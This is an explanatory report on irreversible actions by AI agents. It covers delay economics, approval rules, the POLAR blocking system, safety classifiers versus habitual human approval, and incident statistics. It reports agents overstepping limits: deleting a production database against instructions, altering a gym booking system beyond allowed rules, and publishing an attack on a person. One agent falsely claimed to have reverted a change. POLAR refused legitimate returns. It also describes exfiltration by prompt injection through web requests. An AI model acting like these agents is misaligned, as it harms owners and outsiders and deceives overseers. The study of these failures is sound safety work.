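Let *p* be the probability that an action is a mistake, *L* the loss if a mistaken action goes through, *d* the probability that somebody catches a mistake during the delay, and *c* the cost of waiting. Acting at once has an expected loss of *pL*. Waiting costs *c* and leaves the mistakes that nobody catches, for a total of *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*. Waiting is therefore better when

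$$p\,d\,L > c.$$

If someone can compensate for the mistake, *L* is only the cost of the compensation. The table compares two payments, each with a 1% chance of being a mistake and a 50% chance that somebody would catch it within a day. (All the figures are invented.)

| | $500 refundable purchase | $500,000 wire |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if mistaken (*L*) | $25 to return the goods | $500,000, if the recipient keeps it |
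| Expected saving from a day's delay (*pdL*) | $0.13 | $2,500 |
| Cost of a day's delay (*c*) | $2 of inconvenience | $68 of interest at 5% a year |
| Better choice | Buy now | Wait |

If the shop gave no refunds, the saving on the purchase would rise to $2.50 and waiting would be slightly better. Delaying the wire by a day would be worthwhile even if only one payment in 3,600 were a mistake, but not if the wire had to arrive that afternoon to avoid a $5,000 penalty. In that case, the sender could hold the wire for ten minutes and phone the recipient to check the account number.

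Longer delays bring diminishing returns. Suppose somebody would eventually notice half of all mistaken wires, after four hours on average. If the time to notice follows the same exponential pattern as the copying of exposed data, the best delay for the $500,000 wire is about 22 hours. After that, another hour of delay costs more in interest than it saves by catching mistakes.

### The value of keeping options open

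Economists developed a more general version of this reasoning for decisions about land. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that the chance to learn more is a reason to be cautious about developing wilderness, even for someone indifferent to risk.

OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates this with a forest that its owner can preserve or clear for farming. An owner who leaves it standing for now will learn whether it is valuable. Clearing it later brings a total benefit of 140 either way, while preserving it brings 320 if it is valuable and 60 if it is not. To complete the example, suppose the two outcomes are equally likely and clearing the forest immediately brings 200.

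An owner who had to decide today would clear the forest, because clearing it brings 200 on average and preserving it for good brings 190. An owner who waits can preserve the forest if it turns out to be valuable and clear it if it turns out to be worthless, which brings 230 on average. That is 30 more than clearing it today, even though the forecasts are the same.

The same reasoning applies to the wire, where the unknown is whether the payment is a mistake. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, separates the value of what people learn while they wait from the net value of waiting. For the wire, the first is *pdL*, or $2,500, and the second is *pdL* − *c*, or about $2,430. If a company holds every payment for a day without looking at any of them, it learns nothing, so *d* is zero and the delay is a pure cost.

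The calculation is only as accurate as the estimate of *L*. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which the value of waiting mattered much less than estimating the forests' ordinary benefits correctly. Database owners may have the same problem, because they often don't know beforehand what losing a table would cost them.

### Deciding when an agent should ask

Few people could estimate *p*, *d*, *L* and *c* for every tool call, so designers use simpler rules. Waghmare and Sufi suggest one for each of their five classes. An agent may carry out R0 actions freely and R1 actions if it tells the principal afterwards. It should ask before every R3 action, and before any R2 action that doesn't fit an already approved budget. It should never take an R4 action on its own, although a person can authorise one.

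They also tested a rule that considers the agent's earlier actions. Once an agent has read data during a session, the rule treats any call that could send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list. This addresses a weakness of grading calls separately, since reading a customer list and opening a web page can each look harmless. A web address can carry data, so a manipulated agent could leak the list by opening a page on the attacker's site.

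Waghmare and Sufi applied the rules to 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from two public benchmarks. One simulates customer service, and the other hides malicious instructions in the material an agent reads. The table shows how many approval requests each rule would have caused in 1,209 ordinary runs, and in how many attacks it would have stopped the harmful action. The attack counts cover only the 29 of 47 successful attacks that the researchers could trace to a particular action.

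| Rule | Approval requests in ordinary runs | Attack actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only before high-severity actions | 1,087 | 9 of 29 |
| Ask before anything that writes | 1,895 | 18 of 29 |
| Session rule | 1,904 | 29 of 29 |

The session rule stopped 11 more attacks than the simple write rule and required nine more requests. It stopped those 11 only because it counted web reading as a possible disclosure. When the researchers treated web visits as ordinary reading, it stopped 18 attacks, the same number as the write rule. This is good evidence for monitoring web requests, but it comes from one set of attacks on one fairly old model.

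The rule would also interrupt people often. Of the 770 ordinary runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request for approval. No live users took part, so the study can't show whether people would have approved the right actions. A refusal might also have changed what the agent did next, but the replay kept counting the later actions from the original run.

### Refusing actions that have no inverse

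POLAR, the system by Kang and colleagues, refuses some actions without asking anyone. Before an agent changes anything, POLAR searches a hand-written list of tools for a sequence of steps that would reverse the change. Each step *u* gets a score φ(*u*) from 0 to 1. An exact inverse can score 1, an irreversible step scores 0, and a compensating step falls in between. The whole sequence π scores as badly as its worst step:

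$$\phi(\pi) = \min_{u \in \pi} \phi(u).$$

POLAR blocks the call if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80. It doesn't carry out the reversal or simulate the result, so a mistake in the list could lead it to approve a call that nobody can undo.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR in the same benchmark comparison as the simplified saga, using six models on airline, retail and telecoms tasks. POLAR raised the average task score in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and domain. It helped four weaker models with airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it usually made the stronger models worse. In retail, it cut gpt-oss-120B's score by more than half, as the saga had done. POLAR had blocked that model's attempts to return delivered goods 150 times, although a return can be a legitimate request.

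The airline gains may have little to do with the search. In one test, POLAR could accept only exact inverses, and it blocked almost every change because the airline list contained none. The score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same set of tests. Refusing nearly everything may be an improvement for a weak agent that often makes wrong changes. Nobody checked whether the blocked actions would have caused harm.

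Earlier researchers tried to train agents to avoid irreversible actions. In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed a penalty for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. The agent loses reward when its actions reduce the number of states it can still reach. If it breaks a vase, for example, it can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole. Like the planning theorists' definition, the penalty works best in a small simulated world where a researcher can list the states.

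### What developers and governments ask for

The main AI developers rely partly on the model's judgment. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, says they should consider how reversible a harm would be. It also says Claude should not take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even if a user asks for them. But it treats unnecessary check-ins during simple tasks as a fault. The delay inequality helps explain this, since a question takes some of the user's attention and is worth asking only if it's likely enough to prevent a serious mistake.

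OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) asks a model to identify which actions depend on its assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask the user about those assumptions where appropriate. It also recommends limiting side effects, to reduce the harm when the model understands the task but carries it out badly. The PocketOS agent failed to do the first when it guessed which system the volume belonged to.

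The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and researchers, recommends software that monitors an agent as it works and can stop it or call in a person. Its *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* bases the strength of this monitoring on the stakes, the reversibility of the actions and what the agent's design allows it to do, such as choosing its own tools. Its examples of irreversible actions are financial transactions, deleting or overwriting data, and sending communications.

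Government agencies put more weight on limits outside the model. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. According to Cybersecurity Dive, they also want a person to approve actions where mistakes could have serious consequences, such as deleting critical records. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum* similarly asks Australian government departments to make human intervention possible for irreversible or high-risk actions.

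Limits enforced outside the model are safer to rely on, because an agent can break a rule it has been given, as the PocketOS agent did. Restricting agents to low-risk tasks is hard to apply, because a task can sound low-risk and still lead to harm. In an incident described in GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), someone in Australia used an AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse the removal. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded by repeating its advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks and have a person review their actions. Human review is the more useful part of that advice here, because the danger came from the assistant's actions rather than the user's request.

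### Approving by habit

Human approval protects against mistakes only if people read what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in its programming agent. Most of those requests may be harmless, so Anthropic also tested whether people refuse dangerous ones. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

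Anthropic's automatic check, a classifier that reviews each tool call, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. The gap is too large to dismiss, even though the study supports a product that Anthropic sells and the testers had less to lose than owners would, since they were not working on their own projects.

Adding human review of every command to the classifier would have helped very little. The classifier let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers refused only six of them. Together, the classifier and the testers would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

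Users rejected 39% of the overall plans that Claude presented for approval, which suggests that they do read some requests. This supports asking people less often and about more important things. Anthropic made the classifier the default for most individual and team users in August 2026. Some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, stay blocked even if the user asks for them, so the user has to switch modes or run the command themselves. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems.

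The classifier missed 12% of the deliberately difficult cases that the safety company Apollo Research used to attack it, and 7% after Anthropic improved it. An owner should therefore keep backups even when the classifier approves an action.

Narrowing an agent's permissions avoids relying on inattentive approvers, but somebody has to maintain those permissions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes running an agent in a sandbox as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. A user frustrated by this work may switch off the protection altogether.

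### Labels that go out of date

A label such as "reversible" can become wrong when the tool changes. When Railway added its delay in April 2026, deleting a volume through the API became recoverable, although the name of the request stayed the same. Removing such a delay would be more dangerous, because an agent that had learned to treat deletion as recoverable would keep doing so.

Permissions can go out of date in the same way. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that if a system checks an agent's permissions only when the agent starts, an attacker can use an approval that should no longer apply. They recommend checking permissions at each request.

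Labels for reversibility are harder to check because they depend on things outside the program, such as whether last night's backup worked. Before an important action, the system could confirm that a recent backup exists, much as Waghmare and Sufi's software checks for a saved copy before a file edit. Their default of R4 for unknown tools also guards against missing labels, but it produces more prompts for people to approve by habit.

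### When waiting causes the harm

The cost *c* in the inequality can be more serious than a few dollars of interest. Suppose an agent finds that a private folder is open to the public and asks for permission to close it. If people copy the data as fast as systems downloaded the malicious package that Claude published, someone will very probably have a copy within ten minutes.

The OECD makes the same point about climate policy. Waiting for better science avoids spending money that nobody can recover, but warming continues in the meantime, and that may be irreversible too. The decision-maker therefore has to compare two possible losses, and waiting for approval is not automatically the safe choice.

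Owners can handle many such cases by approving the urgent actions in advance. An agent could immediately close a folder or cancel a pending trade, but need permission to open a folder and wait before placing a new trade. This works less well for machinery, because shutting off a pump can be as dangerous as leaving it on.

### Reversible steps with an irreversible result

A series of actions can be irreversible even when each one looks safe. Suppose a company has three copies of a customer file, and an agent tidying up storage deletes them one at a time. After each of the first two deletions, somebody can restore the file from a remaining copy. The third deletion uses the same command but destroys the data. If the system labels the command "reversible" at the start and doesn't count the remaining copies, it will approve all three.

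POLAR's method of taking the worst step would not by itself catch a series of deletions that removes every copy of the same data, because each deletion could get a good score. Someone would have to add a condition that another copy must exist, and POLAR can check such conditions against the current state.

A cap of $10,000 on each bank transfer does not stop an agent from sending $500,000 in 50 transfers. A daily limit on the total would stop it, provided that one system counts all the transfers. If a company gives five agents a daily limit of $10,000 each, it could lose up to $50,000 a day, or $100,000 if each agent can use two bank accounts that count transfers separately.

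## How the cases compare and what present use shows

Limits and approvals take time, so it helps to know which actions need them. An action's domain is a weak guide. Comparing the main cases suggests that recovery depends mostly on whether Waghmare and Sufi's three requirements are met: a full record of the prior state exists, someone has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has acted on the change.

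| Case | Record of the prior state | Who could undo the action | Outsiders acting on it | Undo window | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes PocketOS's database | Yes, in Railway's own backups | Only Railway | Yes, customers entered new bookings in an old copy | None | Data restored in about two days; a weekend of work lost |
| Second Railway customer deletes a database with the same request | Possibly | Only Railway | Not known | None | Lost, according to Railway's support staff |
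| Third Railway customer deletes a database service | Yes, the volume still existed | The customer | Not known | Probably 48 hours | Restored |
| Agent's script deletes 48,218 files | Mostly none; the script also emptied Git's store | The owner, but without a copy | None known | None | No confirmed recovery |
| Citibank wires $894 million to Revlon's lenders | Yes | The lenders, or a court | Yes, ten managers kept about $500 million | Minutes at most | Returned or settled after 28 months |
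| Lobstar Wilde sends a stranger 52.4 million tokens | Yes, on the blockchain | Only the recipient | Yes, he sold them in about 15 minutes | Seconds | Lost |
| Bithumb credits customers with bitcoin by mistake | Yes, in its own database | Bithumb | Mostly not | Until a customer sold or withdrew the coins | Most credits reversed |
| Knight Capital floods the market with orders | Yes | The exchange | Yes, in millions of trades | Same day, for extreme prices only | Trades in six stocks cancelled; loss of over $460 million |
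| Quoine's platform pays 250 times the market price for ether | Yes | Quoine, though its contract forbade it | Yes, B2C2 had resold nearly a third of the bitcoin | None under the contract | Reversed, but Quoine then owed B2C2 money |
| Microsoft link exposes 38 terabytes | Yes, the old access setting | Microsoft, for the link but not for any copies | Not known | Until someone copied the data | Link closed; secrecy possibly lost |
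| Agent publishes an attack on Scott Shambaugh | Yes | The operator, for the original page only | Yes, readers believed and shared it | Until the first reader | Apology; the attack stayed online |
| Cruise taxi drags a pedestrian | None possible | Nobody | The victim was an outsider | None | Money paid; injury remains |

### What separates the outcomes

Reversing an action requires a record of the prior state, but having one is a weak predictor of success. Nine of the twelve cases clearly had a record, including Lobstar Wilde's transfer, which anyone can still look up on the blockchain. The owner got back all or most of what was affected, and kept it without paying for it, in only three of those nine (PocketOS, Bithumb and the third Railway customer).

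Whether outsiders were involved is a much better guide to whether a change could be fully undone. Wherever outsiders had clearly acted on the change, something stayed different afterwards, even for PocketOS, which had to merge two sets of bookings. The main exception is the loss of the 48,218 files, which involved no outsiders but could not be reversed because the owner had no copy.

The authority to restore data explains the odd pair of cases at Railway. Neither PocketOS nor the second customer could restore its data alone, so their chances of recovery depended on what Railway's staff knew and did.

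The undo window usually closes when one of the three requirements fails, so it is largely not a separate factor. Railway's 48-hour window ends when the company destroys the record. The window for a wire transfer lasts a few minutes and ends when the sender loses the authority to cancel it. The window for a published post ends once somebody has read it.

Results can vary as much within a domain as between domains. Lobstar Wilde and Bithumb both sent cryptocurrency to the wrong people in February 2026, but Bithumb's mistake existed only in a database it controlled. The three Railway customers all deleted databases, with three different results. Domains still differ in how often the requirements hold, since a database is easy to copy and a person's health can't be copied.

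Twelve well-documented cases can't show how common each result is. An AI agent acted in only four of them (PocketOS, the deleted files, Lobstar Wilde and the attack on Shambaugh), so the table is better evidence about recovery than about agents.

### Whether today's mistakes are mostly recoverable

People often find it reassuring to think that owners can recover most of what agents damage. The best-known database deletions fit this idea, since both PocketOS and Jason Lemkin recovered their data.

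Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, filtered 16,586 GitHub problem reports about coding tools and confirmed 547 safety failures. Of these, 170 (31%) involved data loss. In 134, the agent had run, without permission, commands that permanently delete data, code or system files. One agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code, which the problem report described as 23 days of work.

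They rated 326 of the failures high or critical. On their scale, "critical" means immediate, irreversible harm, and "high" means severe harm that people can repair with a lot of manual work. Because the figure combines the two ratings, it gives only an upper limit of 60% on the irreversible share, which could be 5% or 50%.

Their idea of irreversible harm is also broader than Waghmare and Sufi's. One of their examples of critical harm is an agent that set up an oversized database and other unneeded services on Microsoft's cloud. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30. A refund could fully compensate the developer, if Microsoft agreed to one.

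The sample probably overstates permanent loss among coding mistakes, because a developer who quickly restores a file from Git has little reason to file a report. It also covers only coding tools, so it contains few of the mistaken payments and messages that are hardest to undo.

Some recoverable mistakes stay unrepaired because the owner believes they are already fixed. In another of the reports, a user told an agent to add code without changing any existing code, but the agent changed a configuration file anyway. When the user complained, the agent falsely claimed to have reverted the change.

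### Anthropic's count of irreversible actions

The most direct measurement of how often agents take irreversible actions comes from Anthropic, which sampled 998,481 tool calls made through its public API in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude rated each call, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where copies and version histories are common. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up no more than a few percent.

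This is good evidence that most of what agents did at that time was reversible, but the exact figure is shaky for several reasons:

- Claude rated the calls, and Anthropic's staff could not read the underlying data because of privacy rules. They checked the ratings against internal data where they could.
- Claude judged each call separately. It would have missed a series of deletions that only together destroyed every copy of a file.
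- The sample came from one company's models.
- Some actions may have been simulated. Anthropic could not tell whether a trade that Claude ordered ever took place, and it suspected that many apparent data thefts were security tests.
- Sampling by call gives more weight to agents that make many calls, such as a programming agent that edits the same file 50 times.

The 0.8% figure also depends on the definition of "irreversible". Anthropic counts an email to a customer as irreversible, whereas Zhai and colleagues would call it compensable. If much of the 0.8% consists of emails, the share would be smaller under their definition.

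Waghmare and Sufi's registry gives a very different impression. They put 115 of its 536 tools in R4, the irreversible class. That is 21% of all the tools and 57% of the 203 that change anything. These draft labels grade a tool by its broadest effect and don't measure how often it is used. An agent may have a tool that can run any database command and use it only to look things up. The two figures are compatible, and together they suggest that many agents could do irreversible things that they rarely do.

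Nobody appears to have repeated the 0.8% estimate, but there are newer figures on serious harm. In May and June 2026, Anthropic had a model grade Claude Code sessions that its safety system had already flagged, on a scale from 0 (fully reversible) to 10 (irreversible harm to a whole company). Deleting rows from a live database scored 7. Among sessions where users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained an action of at least 7 that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. The share was 2.4% where an automatic classifier checked the actions.

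Those percentages apply only to flagged sessions, so the share among all sessions must be much lower if the flagging works. They also come from a post promoting the classifier. The scale also mixes severity with reversibility, since an owner with a good backup can restore deleted rows.

### What 0.8% means over a long task

A small share per call can add up over a long task. If every call had the same independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one irreversible call in a run of *n* would be

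$$P = 1 - (1 - 0.008)^n.$$

| Calls in the run | Chance of at least one irreversible call |
|---|---|
| 10 | 8% |
| 38 | 26% |
| 100 | 55% |
| 500 | 98% |

*Agents for Everyone* (2026) describes a workshop in which data curators used Claude Code. The logs contain 5,816 tool calls over 153 sessions, so the figure of 38 calls per session is a real average. The 26% figure is much less believable, because many of those calls only read files or looked up terms.

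Irreversible calls are not independent. They come in clusters, since an agent that answers customers sends emails all day and an agent that fixes code may never send one. If every run has 100 calls, the average is 0.8 irreversible calls per run. Assuming independence, the chance that a given run has at least one is 55%. But if 8% of runs contain ten each and the rest contain none, the chance is 8%, and if the calls are spread as evenly as possible, it is 80%.

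Most of these calls are also what the user wanted, such as sending an email. If 1% of irreversible calls were mistakes (an invented figure), an agent would make one irreversible mistake in every 12,500 calls. A person might never see one, but a company whose agents made a million calls a day would have 80 a day.

### What incident databases can and cannot show

Usage data from developers covers ordinary work but includes little about what happened afterwards, whereas incident databases record outcomes but little ordinary work. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, a 2026 taxonomy of agent failures, draws on two of the best-known public incident databases, which hold 2,249 and 1,505 records before duplicates are removed. Both summarise incidents and link to media reports.

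*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) is probably the most useful collection of incidents for agents. It has 487 records compiled from public disclosures between 2022 and September 2026. Of these, 92 are safety failures with no attacker, and 87 of those harmed somebody. These failures show that agents and other autonomous systems cause damage by accident, which some tests don't cover. In the security benchmark InjecAgent, for example, an attacker triggers all 1,054 test cases.

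The registry can't show what share of the damage people undid. Kumar and colleagues created fields for reversibility and financial loss, but the sources had too little information to analyse either. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources also have no information on how any safety control performed.

The registry's percentages mostly reflect who publishes. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted as an agent, 24% involved real harm. The share rose to 40% when Kumar and colleagues left out the ten largest sources. They say the registry can't be used to estimate failure rates. Their employer sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest they disclose, but this caution does little to help its sales.

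Unequal reporting of recoveries and losses could hide almost any true recovery rate. Suppose owners undo 950 of 1,000 mistakes and permanently lose something in the other 50. If the press reports one in 95 recoveries and one in five losses, a database of press reports will hold ten of each, and the recovery rate will appear to be 50% instead of 95%.

The bias can also run the other way. PocketOS's recovery made international news, while the customer who lost a database to the same request wrote one post on a support forum. An owner whose data somebody secretly copied may not know there is anything to report. Near misses seldom appear unless a company has a reason to publish them. For example, in a post promoting its classifier, Anthropic described how the classifier stopped Claude from carrying out a mass deletion on Anthropic's own systems that would have interrupted training jobs on hundreds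 of processors.

The OECD's AI-generated entry on the well-known Lobstar Wilde case is misleading. It values the lost tokens at $441,000, but the man who received them got about $40,000 for them.

### From today's mistakes to worse ones

The cases are often used to argue that worse is coming. The argument has four premises, and people tend to leave the last one unstated:

1. Agents make destructive mistakes.
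2. At present, people can undo many of these mistakes, which limits the damage.
3. Agents are moving into work where people can't undo mistakes.
4. Agents will make mistakes there about as often as they do now.

If all four are true, the same mistakes will do more damage.

The evidence for the first premise is strong, at least as a claim that such mistakes happen. Nobody knows the rate.

The second is partly true. PocketOS and Lemkin both recovered their data, but PocketOS recovered it only from a copy that Railway's customers had no reason to count on. Other mistakes did limited damage only because the stakes were small. Lobstar Wilde began with $50,000 in its wallet, and a bank's agent might control much more.

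Agents clearly have more powerful tools than they used to. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, tracked 177,436 publicly available agent tools. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that change something, rather than read or analyse it, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. The number of tool packages that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

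But Stein's figures measure installations, not how often payment tools are used to make payments, and developers may install a tool just to try it. Software tools still made up 90% of tool package downloads. Even in high-stakes occupations, the tools mostly helped with less dangerous tasks, such as processing medical images rather than authorising prescriptions.

Coding is growing quickly as well. According to a later report by Anthropic, coding agents are active in more than twice as large a share of GitHub projects as in late 2025. Software could therefore keep its large share of agents' work even as the number of mistaken payments rises, and the damage depends on that number.

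The argument depends most on its fourth premise, which the cases don't test. There is good reason to doubt it, because fields with dangerous actions often have better checks than those on a small company's database. When a Citigroup trader mistakenly entered an order for $444 billion in 2022, automatic blocks, a slow trading algorithm and the trader's own cancellation limited sales to $1.4 billion. PocketOS had no comparable safeguards between its agent and its data.

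Those checks suit people who make a few large decisions, but an agent can make thousands of small ones. People also seem to supervise agents less when the work gets harder. Anthropic's usage study estimated that people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Most of that work was not dangerous, so people might supervise payments or machinery much more closely.

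Agents might also be more careful when the stakes are high. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but a complex task is not necessarily a dangerous one. An agent can also be careful only about dangers it recognises. The PocketOS agent wrongly guessed that it was deleting a test volume, which would have carried little risk.

Institutions can also keep agents out, as several US banks did in October 2026. This will work best where one company controls all access, and less well against agents that operate a web browser as a person would, because a bank may not be able to tell them from its customers. Tools for open-ended work, including browser control, grew from 41% to 50% of downloads in Stein's data. Cryptocurrency networks have no bank that could refuse access.

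The harder mistakes are to undo, the more of them these protections have to prevent. Suppose owners can undo nine in ten mistakes in software but only one in ten mistaken payments (both figures are invented). A payment mistake is then nine times as likely to be permanent. If the sums at stake are the same, checks, caution and restrictions together would have to prevent eight out of nine payment mistakes to keep the damage per task at the level in software. Industrial plants and stock exchanges have probably prevented a larger share than that, but it is much less clear that a small business will when it gives an agent its bank password.
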